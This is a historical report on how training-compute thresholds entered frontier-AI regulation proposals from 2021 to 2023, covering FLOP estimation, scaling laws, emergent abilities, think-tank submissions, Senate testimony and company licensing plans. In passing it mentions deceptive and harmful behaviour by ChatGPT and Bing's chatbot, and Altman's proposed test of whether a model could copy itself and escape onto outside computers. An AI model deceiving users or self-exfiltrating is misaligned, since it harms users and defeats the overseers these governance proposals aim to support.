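# How training-compute thresholds entered proposals to regulate frontier AI, 2021 to 2023

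## What training compute is and what was known about it by 2023

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra duties. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the US government about powerful models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say thresholds should serve as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

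The idea of using training-compute thresholds to regulate AI was only a few years old when governments took it up. Between 2021 and 2023 it moved from think-tank papers into company proposals, testimony to Congress and Senate frameworks. Its proponents relied on the small body of research then available on how much compute AI models used and how much it improved them. Some of that research has held up better than the rest.

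### FLOP and FLOP/s

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train one, developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts each next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. This process repeats for billions or trillions of tokens. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, the usual way computers store numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP), the unit used to measure training compute.

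FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. People often confuse the two, partly because many research papers write "FLOPs" when they mean the total. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip of the period, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If it ran at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The distinction matters legally because the 2023 executive order used FLOP for training runs and FLOP/s for computing clusters.

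### Two ways to estimate it

Developers rarely report a model's total training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide that Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues first published in January 2022, describes two methods.

One method counts the operations that the model's design requires. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, which is the approximation that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used:

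training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.1 × 10^23. The figures differ more for DeepMind's Gopher, where the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 and DeepMind's researchers used 5.76 × 10^23. That 14 percent gap hardly matters, because the thresholds under discussion were factors of ten apart.

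The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's guide suggests 30 percent for large language models, and lists reported figures from 25 percent for GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA.

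Take an invented run on 10,000 A100 chips that lasts 90 days:

- The cluster's peak speed is 10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 3.12 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- At 30 percent utilisation it achieves about 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds.
- The total comes to about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

At 50 percent utilisation, the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days. An outsider who knows the exact chips and dates but has to guess the utilisation can therefore still overestimate the total by two thirds. At 30 percent utilisation, this cluster would need nearly three and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

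### What outsiders thought the leading models had used

Until about 2022, developers of large models commonly published the parameter and token counts used in the first method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not disclose the training compute of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 or Claude 2. The figures usually cited for these four models are outsiders' estimates, like those in the public database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

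| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published details |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 5.0 × 10^23 | Published details |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published details |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2022 | about 2.6 × 10^24 | Outsiders' estimate |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 2023 | about 3.9 × 10^24 | Outsiders' estimate |
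| PaLM 2 | Google | 2023 | about 7.3 × 10^24 | Outsiders' estimate |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | about 2.1 × 10^25 | Outsiders' estimate |

The PaLM 2 estimate rests on thin evidence, since it depends entirely on press reports from May 2023 that gave the model 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 7.3 × 10^24 operations. Still, the order of magnitude was reasonably clear, and so was GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of 10^26 operations, perhaps three times as much compute as any other model in the table.

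### Performance on the training objective improves predictably

The case for watching compute depended on more compute making models better. The main evidence came from scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to the model's loss. Loss is the score that training is designed to lower. For a language model, it measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

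Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many models, from under a thousand parameters up to 1.5 billion, and varied the size, the amount of data and the compute. The loss fell along a smooth curve. When a model's size suited the amount of compute, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore cut the loss by only a little over 3 percent, and multiplying it by a hundred cut the loss by about a fifth. People were impressed that the same relation held over many orders of magnitude, which meant that a developer could forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones.

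Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) kept the general finding but changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to training schedules. The earlier team had used one schedule length for every model and judged shorter training by the loss partway through a longer run. That loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at the same point, so the method underestimated how well models perform when trained on less data, which distorted the advice on size.

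DeepMind then tested its recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters but trained on 300 billion tokens, so the two used roughly the same compute. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its score of 67.5 percent on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, was more than seven points higher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the analysis and found that the recipe holds up.

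Chinchilla showed that parameter count was a poor basis for a regulatory threshold, since it outperformed Gopher with a quarter as many parameters. Training compute looked like a better measure, but a compute threshold would have treated the two models the same, even though better methods had made Chinchilla more capable with the same number of operations. Such improvements in methods, known as algorithmic progress, became a standing objection to compute thresholds.

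### The compute of leading models was growing fast

Estimates of how quickly developers were increasing training compute differed. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked at 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered more than 120 notable systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth. Before 2010 compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip density. From 2010 it doubled about every six months, quadrupling each year.

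The six-month doubling time is the figure people repeated, often without a caveat about the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues separately examined a group of very large models, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than their contemporaries. Compute for these models doubled closer to every ten months. But the group had only 16 models, chosen partly by intuition, and the researchers warned that the slower rate might be noise. They found no slowdown after 2015 when they looked only at record-setting models. The evidence was thinnest for the largest models, which were the ones regulators cared about.

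No existing model reached the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023. If training compute doubled every six months, a developer starting from GPT-4's estimated compute would pass it after about 14 months. If compute doubled every ten months, this would take nearly two years.

By 2026 the growth in training compute had, if anything, sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train.

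### Foundation models

Training compute does not measure how broad a model's abilities are. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, played nothing but Go, yet training the broader GPT-3 three years later took only about one and a half times as much compute. The 2023 proposals were mostly about broad models, so they usually paired the compute figure with another concept.

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, with large language models as the standard example. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, adopts this definition and identifies two tests in it, breadth of training data and breadth of use. A model trained on general web text passes both, while one trained on weather data fails the first and one that only generates music fails the second. The paper also concedes that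 "broad" is vague for a legal text, and suggests that a regulator might instead list particular types of model or behaviour.

A foundation model can perform too many tasks for anyone to test them all, so its developer may not know what the model can do. Researchers had begun to report this problem.

### Some abilities appeared without warning

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but not whether it can add, unscramble a word or answer questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that were absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, which they called emergent. In three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did so at about 10^23 FLOP. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences,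 even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

This finding was the most worrying for policy. If dangerous skills arrived in the same way, a developer could not assume that its next model would be harmless just because the last one was. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave this as the first of three reasons why frontier models were hard to regulate.

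In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergence was a mirage produced by the choice of score. If a question requires five correct digits and gives no partial credit, a model that gets each digit right half the time answers about 3 percent of questions correctly, while one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time answers 59 percent correctly. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent tasks the loss was falling in small models whose test scores had not moved. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue.

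*Frontier AI Regulation* replies that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as when the question is whether a car crashes. It adds that even if some smooth measure would have predicted the jump, nobody knows beforehand which measure to choose. The second reply seems stronger for a regulator's purposes, since a jump that is predictable only in hindsight still comes as a surprise. But it rests on the forecasting tools of 2023, and better tools could weaken it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that on four of the supposedly emergent tasks, a measure built from models' scores on other benchmarks could often locate the jump using only models that were barely above chance. Training compute did markedly worse at the same forecast.

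## Think-tank proposals to monitor and report large training runs, 2021 to early 2023

In 2021 researchers were asking governments to collect better information about AI, and compute was one of many measures. By March 2023 a group from three research institutes and OpenAI wanted the UK government to consider making companies report their largest training runs. They did not say how large a run had to be for reporting to apply.

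### Measuring AI from public information

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI kept catching governments off guard because officials lacked detailed and timely information about it. Governments mostly learned about AI by consulting experts when something came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow. They wanted permanent teams inside government to take the same measurements repeatedly, as governments already did for inflation and road traffic.

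The teams would study AI products already on the market and also follow research. The product studies would follow the example of a 2019 exercise in which NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. To follow research, the teams would count publications and track scores on standard tests, along with inputs to AI such as data, funding and compute.

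Officials could estimate compute by reading research papers, as Amodei and Hernandez had done in 2018. Most of the uses Whittlestone and Clark listed for these estimates concerned science policy. The estimates would show how expensive a line of research had become and which groups could afford it. If costs rose ten- or a hundredfold, the government should make sure it could still fund some researchers at that scale. Only one of the eight pilot projects they suggested involved compute. It would track which organisations controlled the talent, computing resources and data that AI depends on, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate.

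Whittlestone and Clark came closer to the later proposals in one passage, where they wrote that the compute used to develop a language model was directly related to its potential for benefit or harm. Monitoring where developers were using large amounts of compute might therefore show officials early on who was about to build a highly capable system. They cited the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues as support, but those laws relate compute to loss. Whittlestone and Clark themselves made the plausible inference that lower loss would mean greater impact on society.

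Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would not have required companies to report anything. In a footnote, they ruled out access to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. The one exception they raised was national security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

This worked only while developers published the details of their models. Once the leading companies stopped, a government relying on public sources would have had the same rough estimates as everyone else.

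### Compute as a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) credit Tim Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to highlight compute's role in AI governance. Lennart Heim took up the subject in a four-part series of online posts, written during a summer fellowship at Stanford and published in September and October 2021.

The third part, *Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim, 2021), argued that compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Large computing centres take up a lot of space and use a great deal of electricity and water. A few cloud companies own much of the hardware, and the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated. Heim had spoken to people in AI governance and found that they largely agreed on the goal of restricting compute for less cautious developers, but not on policies for doing it. Heim also thought it somewhat likely that governments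 would tighten export controls on AI hardware, and that they might even classify it legally as a weapon. A year later the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Heim's own estimate in the series of how fast training compute was growing rested on only 45 systems, because papers rarely gave the total. He therefore also proposed that researchers disclose the compute behind their results, ideally as a condition of publication. Researchers would have reported to one another, with journals and conferences enforcing the requirement, so a company that did not want to publish could have ignored it.

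Heim described the work as exploratory and as a test of his fit for the topic, so the series is better evidence of what people in the field were discussing than of a settled plan. Within a year he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, and was writing to governments.

### Conditions on publicly funded compute

Heim's first detailed scheme for tying duties to an amount of compute applied to academics. In 2022 a US task force was designing the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility that would give university researchers computing power that few of them could afford. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022), Heim and Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, recommended what they called tiered access. The more compute a project received, the more its researchers would have to do to reduce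 the risks.

Researchers who wanted a small amount would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the facility would carry out spot checks. A project at the top end would face much more:

- Its developers would follow NIST's forthcoming framework for managing AI risk and go through an extended review.
- They would agree to policies on whether and how to publish the model.
- Outside auditors might examine the model, or a "red team" might attack it to find its weaknesses.
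- A few dozen researchers might get early access, with rewards for finding flaws.
- The most general and capable models might be available only through an interface that let the operator monitor users and block misuse.

Heim and Anderljung doubted that intended use alone was enough to sort projects by, though they wanted stricter rules for sensitive areas such as health care. They cited scientists whose drug-discovery AI normally steered away from toxic molecules. When the scientists reversed that preference, the system produced several new toxins that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The uses of a general language model are even harder to foresee.

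They called setting the lines between tiers challenging and gave no figure. As a starting point, they suggested a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the most advanced AI systems, probably measured in FLOP. The fraction would apply separately to different fields, because leading protein-folding models needed far less compute than leading language models. They also noted that the final run gives only a lower bound on total compute, since it leaves out earlier experiments.

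A tenth of the compute Google had used for PaLM, for example, would have set the threshold for language models at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3 used. Unlike a fixed number, this threshold would also have risen automatically whenever a developer set a new record.

A public facility was an easy place to try this. The operator already knows how much compute it gives each project, so it does not need to estimate usage or trust anyone's figures. It can also attach conditions to its own resources without a new law. Regulators have neither advantage when a private company trains a model on its own chips.

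The idea reached Congress on 29 September 2022, when Clark testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on emerging computing technologies. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) told the senators that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s. He also said that universities had run most of the large experiments until 2010, but companies now ran the vast majority.

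He asked Congress to pay for more measurement and monitoring of AI development, at home and abroad, as he and Whittlestone had proposed the year before. He now argued mostly from competition with China, stressing that the United States needed to know whether it was ahead. The Chinese company Huawei had published the first public replication of GPT-3 less than a year after OpenAI described the model.

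Clark also supported the National AI Research Resource, partly as a place to work out how to govern powerful AI. He asked which experiments should be authorised to use a large share of the resource, citing GovAI's comment. He noted that most companies were settling such questions in private. But he left the question to the facility's designers and did not ask Congress to make companies report their training runs.

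### The UK Future of Compute Review

The UK had begun a similar exercise on 13 June 2022, when Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the Future of Compute Review. In its announcement, *Chancellor launches review of UK's advanced computing at London Tech Week* (2022), the government asked for an assessment of the country's computing needs over the next decade and cost-effective ways to meet them. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, led the panel. The review was mainly about supply, but its call for evidence included a question about the risks of increasingly widespread compute use. Two groups with overlapping interests used it to raise AI governance.

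Whittlestone, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, wrote one submission with Shahar Avin of CSER, Katherine Collins of Cambridge, and Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) asked the panel to look at increasing the compute available to academics, and at how the government could monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development more broadly. It argued that compute could give the government information about potentially high-risk uses of AI and a practical way to influence them. It outlined a "tiered" approach in which both monitoring and governance depended on the amount of compute, extending the idea of tiers beyond publicly funded facilities.

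GovAI sent the other submission, dated 5 August. In *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) repeated their American proposal in case the UK set up a public fund for compute. They also expected regulatory burdens to start increasing with the capabilities of AI systems over the coming decades, and thought that training compute could become a particularly important factor in setting those burdens. This expectation is close to the principle behind the later thresholds, but none of their five recommendations asked the UK to regulate private developers by compute.

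Ghahramani's panel published the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* on 6 March 2023. The review recommended an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-specification AI chips by summer 2023 and a supercomputer capable of at least 10^18 FLOP/s by 2026.

If those chips were Nvidia A100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as Google used to train PaLM. The panel's proposed public facility could have trained a model close to the 2022 frontier, so conditions on access to it would have had real consequences.

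The panel wrote one paragraph on governing AI. It suggested that the government might consider how AI research is overseen for ethics and safety, since the results could increasingly be used for harmful as well as useful purposes. It also said the government could support research into technical methods for monitoring and verifying the compute used to train and run advanced AI systems. The panel did not include this in its ten recommendations.

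### The joint reply

Whittlestone and Avin signed a response soon afterwards with Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023) welcomed the plans for new computing resources but called the review a missed opportunity because the panel had not addressed how to ensure that people used compute responsibly. It mentioned the deceptive and harmful behaviour of ChatGPT and of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

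CSER announced the reply as the joint work of four institutions, including OpenAI. On its own page for the reply, however, GovAI attributes the views to the individual authors and says they do not represent GovAI's. Sastry's signature is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted as a company.

The signatories complained that the panel's paragraph on risk led to no practical recommendations. That was fair, though they did not mention its suggestion of research into monitoring compute, which was the point on which the panel came closest to them. They asked the government to explore four ideas of its own:

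1. The new AI Research Resource would use tiered access. Anyone who wanted a larger amount of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or accept outside review.
2. AI companies would report training runs above a "very high" threshold to the government, and might later need a licence for them.
3. Companies that sell computing power would have to know who their very large AI customers were. Banks have a similar duty, known as "know your customer", to help prevent money laundering and tax evasion. Providers might check customers against blacklists, or investigate the risk that their services were aiding human rights abuses.
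4. Academics would get access to large models that companies had already trained, so that they could study them without having to build their own.

The second idea was the main departure from 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out privileged access to company information. A reporting requirement obliges a company to tell the government what it is doing, while a licence obliges it to get permission. The signatories wanted reporting to come before licensing, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot that they thought several companies would join. A pilot could have shown whether the procedure worked, but it would have revealed much less about developers who did not want to take part, the ones Heim had worried about in 2021.

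For details, they referred readers to the second recommendation of CLTR's 2022 submission, so the idea of reporting had apparently been circulating since the previous summer.

They gave no figure for "very high" and didn't explain why. Any explanation is guesswork, but they may not have thought a number necessary yet, since the reply was a four-page list of ideas to explore, or they may have expected the pilot to help settle it. Heim and Anderljung had already found the question difficult when the rules applied only to academics.

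They stated more clearly that the scheme would exempt most economically beneficial uses of compute, and even most AI research. It would apply only to increasingly general, large-scale models at leading companies, and they expected the duty to identify customers to cover only a handful of buyers.

Several thresholds would have fitted that description. By the estimates now available, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered PaLM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one of 10^25 would have covered only GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, and one of 10^26 would have covered no models. A fixed threshold would also have covered more models each year as training runs grew. The promise to leave other developers unencumbered therefore depended on both the initial threshold and someone's willingness to raise it.

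Jurisdiction was also a problem, because American companies had trained all three of those models. Google's DeepMind was based in London, but the signatories did not discuss how a British rule would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who would report, to whom and for what

| Proposal | Who supplies the information | Who receives it | Purpose | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Government teams, from public sources | Policymakers | Better policy, research funding, early warning | None |
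| Heim, autumn 2021 | Researchers, in their papers | Other researchers | Better data on compute trends | None |
| Heim and Anderljung, June 2022 | Academics who want public compute | The facility's operator | Finding and reducing risks in large projects | Perhaps a fraction of what leading models used |
| Clark, September 2022 | Government monitoring | Policymakers | Knowing where the US stands, assessing AI systems | None |
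| Whittlestone and colleagues, 2023 | AI companies | UK government | Knowledge and oversight of high-stakes development | "Very high", no figure |

The joint reply would have given officials information that nobody outside the companies had. Officials could also have learned a model's compute before its release, when outsiders usually cannot yet estimate it. But the signatories did not specify whether a company would report before, during or after a run. The timing matters for oversight because a report that arrives after training cannot affect how the company trains the model. They also did not say which part of government would receive the reports, what the reports would contain or what would happen to a company that failed to send one.

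They also did not explain what officials should do with a report. It would show that a run was large, but officials would still need to find out what the model could do. Heim and Anderljung suggested that larger academic projects might face audits, red teams and controls on release. The joint reply still tied outside review to publicly provided compute, while companies would at first only have to report.

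Under these proposals, a university group that used the whole AI Research Resource for three months might have had to submit its model to outside review, while OpenAI, which had probably used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4, would only have had to notify the government. Licensing could have corrected this imbalance, but the signatories left it as a possibility for the future.

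## What AI companies and institutes asked of government, February to July 2023

Altman's remark about insight into training runs, which the signatories of the British reply cited, comes from OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The post refers to "training runs above a certain scale" without defining scale, but the phrase follows a discussion of the growth of compute, so "scale" is most naturally read as compute.

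OpenAI asked governments only to keep themselves informed, and left other measures to developers. It said developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and at some point might need outside review before they started training. It suggested that the most advanced developers might also agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. Unlike a threshold, such a limit would restrict how much larger each training run could be than the last.

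By summer 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft were asking governments to require licences for frontier AI, and researchers at GovAI and other institutes were sending the US government proposals like those they had sent the UK government. The companies and researchers disagreed about whether to decide which models to regulate by compute or by capability, meaning what a model can do.

### Altman at the Senate

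On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023). His written testimony, quoted in the collection *AI labs' statements on governance*, was slightly milder. In it he referred to "licensing or registration requirements", which would have allowed the government to require only that companies inform it.

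Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman what rules he would make. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

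Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman replied that the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, would be to set a compute threshold, which would have to "go up or down as we discover more efficient algorithms". He preferred capability thresholds, which he called "harder to do" but thought "more accurate". When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

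Altman wanted the licence to cover development as well as release, which made his preferred capability threshold difficult to apply. A regulator would have to predict what a model could do before it was trained. In written answers to senators dated 22 June, Altman described the models he had in mind as "likely to prove more capable" than models already shown to be safe (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*). That definition also depends on a forecast, and the planned compute was an obvious basis for one.

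OpenAI already used compute in this way. Altman told the senators that a safety board gave some models a heightened review before release. These were generally models that OpenAI expected to be much more capable than its earlier ones, often because it had trained them with "significantly superior compute resources". Models technically similar to those already released did not go to the board. OpenAI was therefore comparing each new model with its predecessors, so it did not need a fixed number. A regulator covering several companies would have needed a common measure, and Altman listed the precise definition of the models among the open questions.

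He also told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licence was meant for models built as the industry approached AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for existing ones. This would have put the threshold above GPT-4, whether a regulator defined it by compute or capability.

### Other lines proposed at the hearing

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that posed the greatest risk to people, and companies would have to assess the impact of those uses, including by testing for bias. The rules would not depend on a model's compute or general capability, so a small model used to decide who got a loan could face more scrutiny than GPT-4 used to write poems.

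Hirono doubted that this would work for general-purpose systems, because people could ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. Her objection is strong, because a developer releasing a model such as GPT-4 does not know what its users will do with it, so rules about particular uses mostly bind someone else. But rules about use are still needed even when there are rules for the developer. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*, a commentary on the hearing, warned that Altman's thresholds could leave weaker or narrower systems without adequate oversight, and that such systems could be the greater danger because they attract less public attention.

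Marcus was most concerned about how many people a product reached. He worried about companies releasing systems to a hundred million people without outside review, but said that research, or release to a million or ten million people, was a different matter. He suggested a licensing process like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines, in which a company must first argue that the benefits outweigh the harms. A threshold based on users would have been easy to measure, but it would have left companies free to train any model and would not have covered a dangerous model that someone stole or released to a small group.

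Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also asked about a recent open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, said the pause would apply only to systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. Altman opposed a pause of fixed length and said audits and safety standards mattered more. He said OpenAI was not then training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

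### An international inspector

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The paper defined superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, with authority over any superintelligence effort above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold".

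This agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems. As a first step, companies might voluntarily adopt some of its future requirements, which individual countries could then make compulsory.

The three founders wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that their plan was workable. Heim had noted in 2021 that large computing centres need a lot of space and power, so compute could also help an agency find the developers it had to inspect, even if the legal threshold was based on capability.

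In February OpenAI had raised the possibility of limiting the growth of compute. In May its founders suggested that leading developers could instead agree to limit the yearly growth in "AI capability at the frontier". Limiting capability comes closer to the real concern, but it is harder to check because it requires an agreed way to measure capability.

Quartz pointed out that the IAEA has had problems. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left the agency in 1994. In 2019 the IAEA's director general said that budget cuts and wider access to nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. OpenAI's founders did not explain how an AI agency would deal with a country that refused to admit its inspectors.

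### Microsoft's licences for models and data centres

Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023) on 25 May, with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. The company endorsed Altman's call for licensing and proposed different rules for different parts of the industry. Existing law would govern applications, so a bank that used AI to approve mortgages would still have to obey anti-discrimination law. A new agency would license the small class of "highly capable" models underlying the applications, and the data centres that ran them.

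Microsoft differed from Altman on where to start, suggesting that governments might begin with "a compute-based threshold" and replace it with one based on capability "in short order". It called training compute "one tractable proxy for model capabilities", but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last as algorithms and architectures improved. It said that defining the dangerous capabilities themselves would be more durable but much more complex. Its proposal is perhaps the clearest statement of this compromise by any company in the period. The plan depended on capability tests arriving soon, but Microsoft set no deadline for them.

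A developer seeking a licence could expect several duties:

- It would notify the regulator before starting a large training run.
- It would assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities.
- Its own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release.
- It would keep monitoring the model afterwards.

Data centre operators would also need a licence and have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. Like the British reply, Microsoft's proposal included a "know your customer" duty, which it applied to both developers and data centre operators. Developers of powerful models would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. In sensitive cases, operators would have to know who was using the models. They might also report to the regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

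With both duties, the regulator could compare a developer's notice with the data centre's report and detect an undeclared run. This improved on a rule that relied on developers alone, but the comparison is less useful when the developer and the operator are the same company or close partners. Microsoft itself had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, exclusively for OpenAI.

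### The answers to two consultations

While the companies were making these proposals, two parts of the US government asked for advice. The first was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), dated 13 April, sought views on policies that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, effective, ethical and safe. It received about 1,447 written replies, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

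OpenAI replied on 12 June with its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), which noted that its approach required "a unique scale of computing resources" and called this a "promising basis" for extra duties on developers like itself. A month earlier, Altman had told the Senate that a compute threshold was the easy option and a capability threshold the better one. The comment used both compute and capability. It suggested that developers might have to disclose and register training runs that they expected to produce highly capable models, and might need a licence to create a model likely to surpass those already shown to be safe. OpenAI also thought that licensing providers of computing power, as Microsoft had proposed, could help with enforcement.

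Anthropic (2023) separated the two measures more clearly, using the size of a training run for registration and an assessment of the model's risk for release. It recommended that developers register "large AI training runs" in a confidential registry run by their home country's government, including the model's type and specifications and the computing infrastructure behind it. If a model exceeded a separate risk threshold and the developer's safety measures were not good enough, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic left some important details to be settled, including which agency should receive the information.

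Google emphasized existing agencies. Its mid-May white paper, which Microsoft quoted with approval, urged governments to "direct sectoral regulators" to update their rules and enforcement to cover AI. This position was closer to Montgomery's than to Altman's, so the largest firms were not united behind a new licensing agency.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened the other consultation, on national priorities for AI, in May. OSTP asked, among other things, whether the government could learn from sectors that used registration, certification or licensing. Researchers at GovAI answered on 7 July and researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on 20 July. Both groups wrote in a personal capacity.

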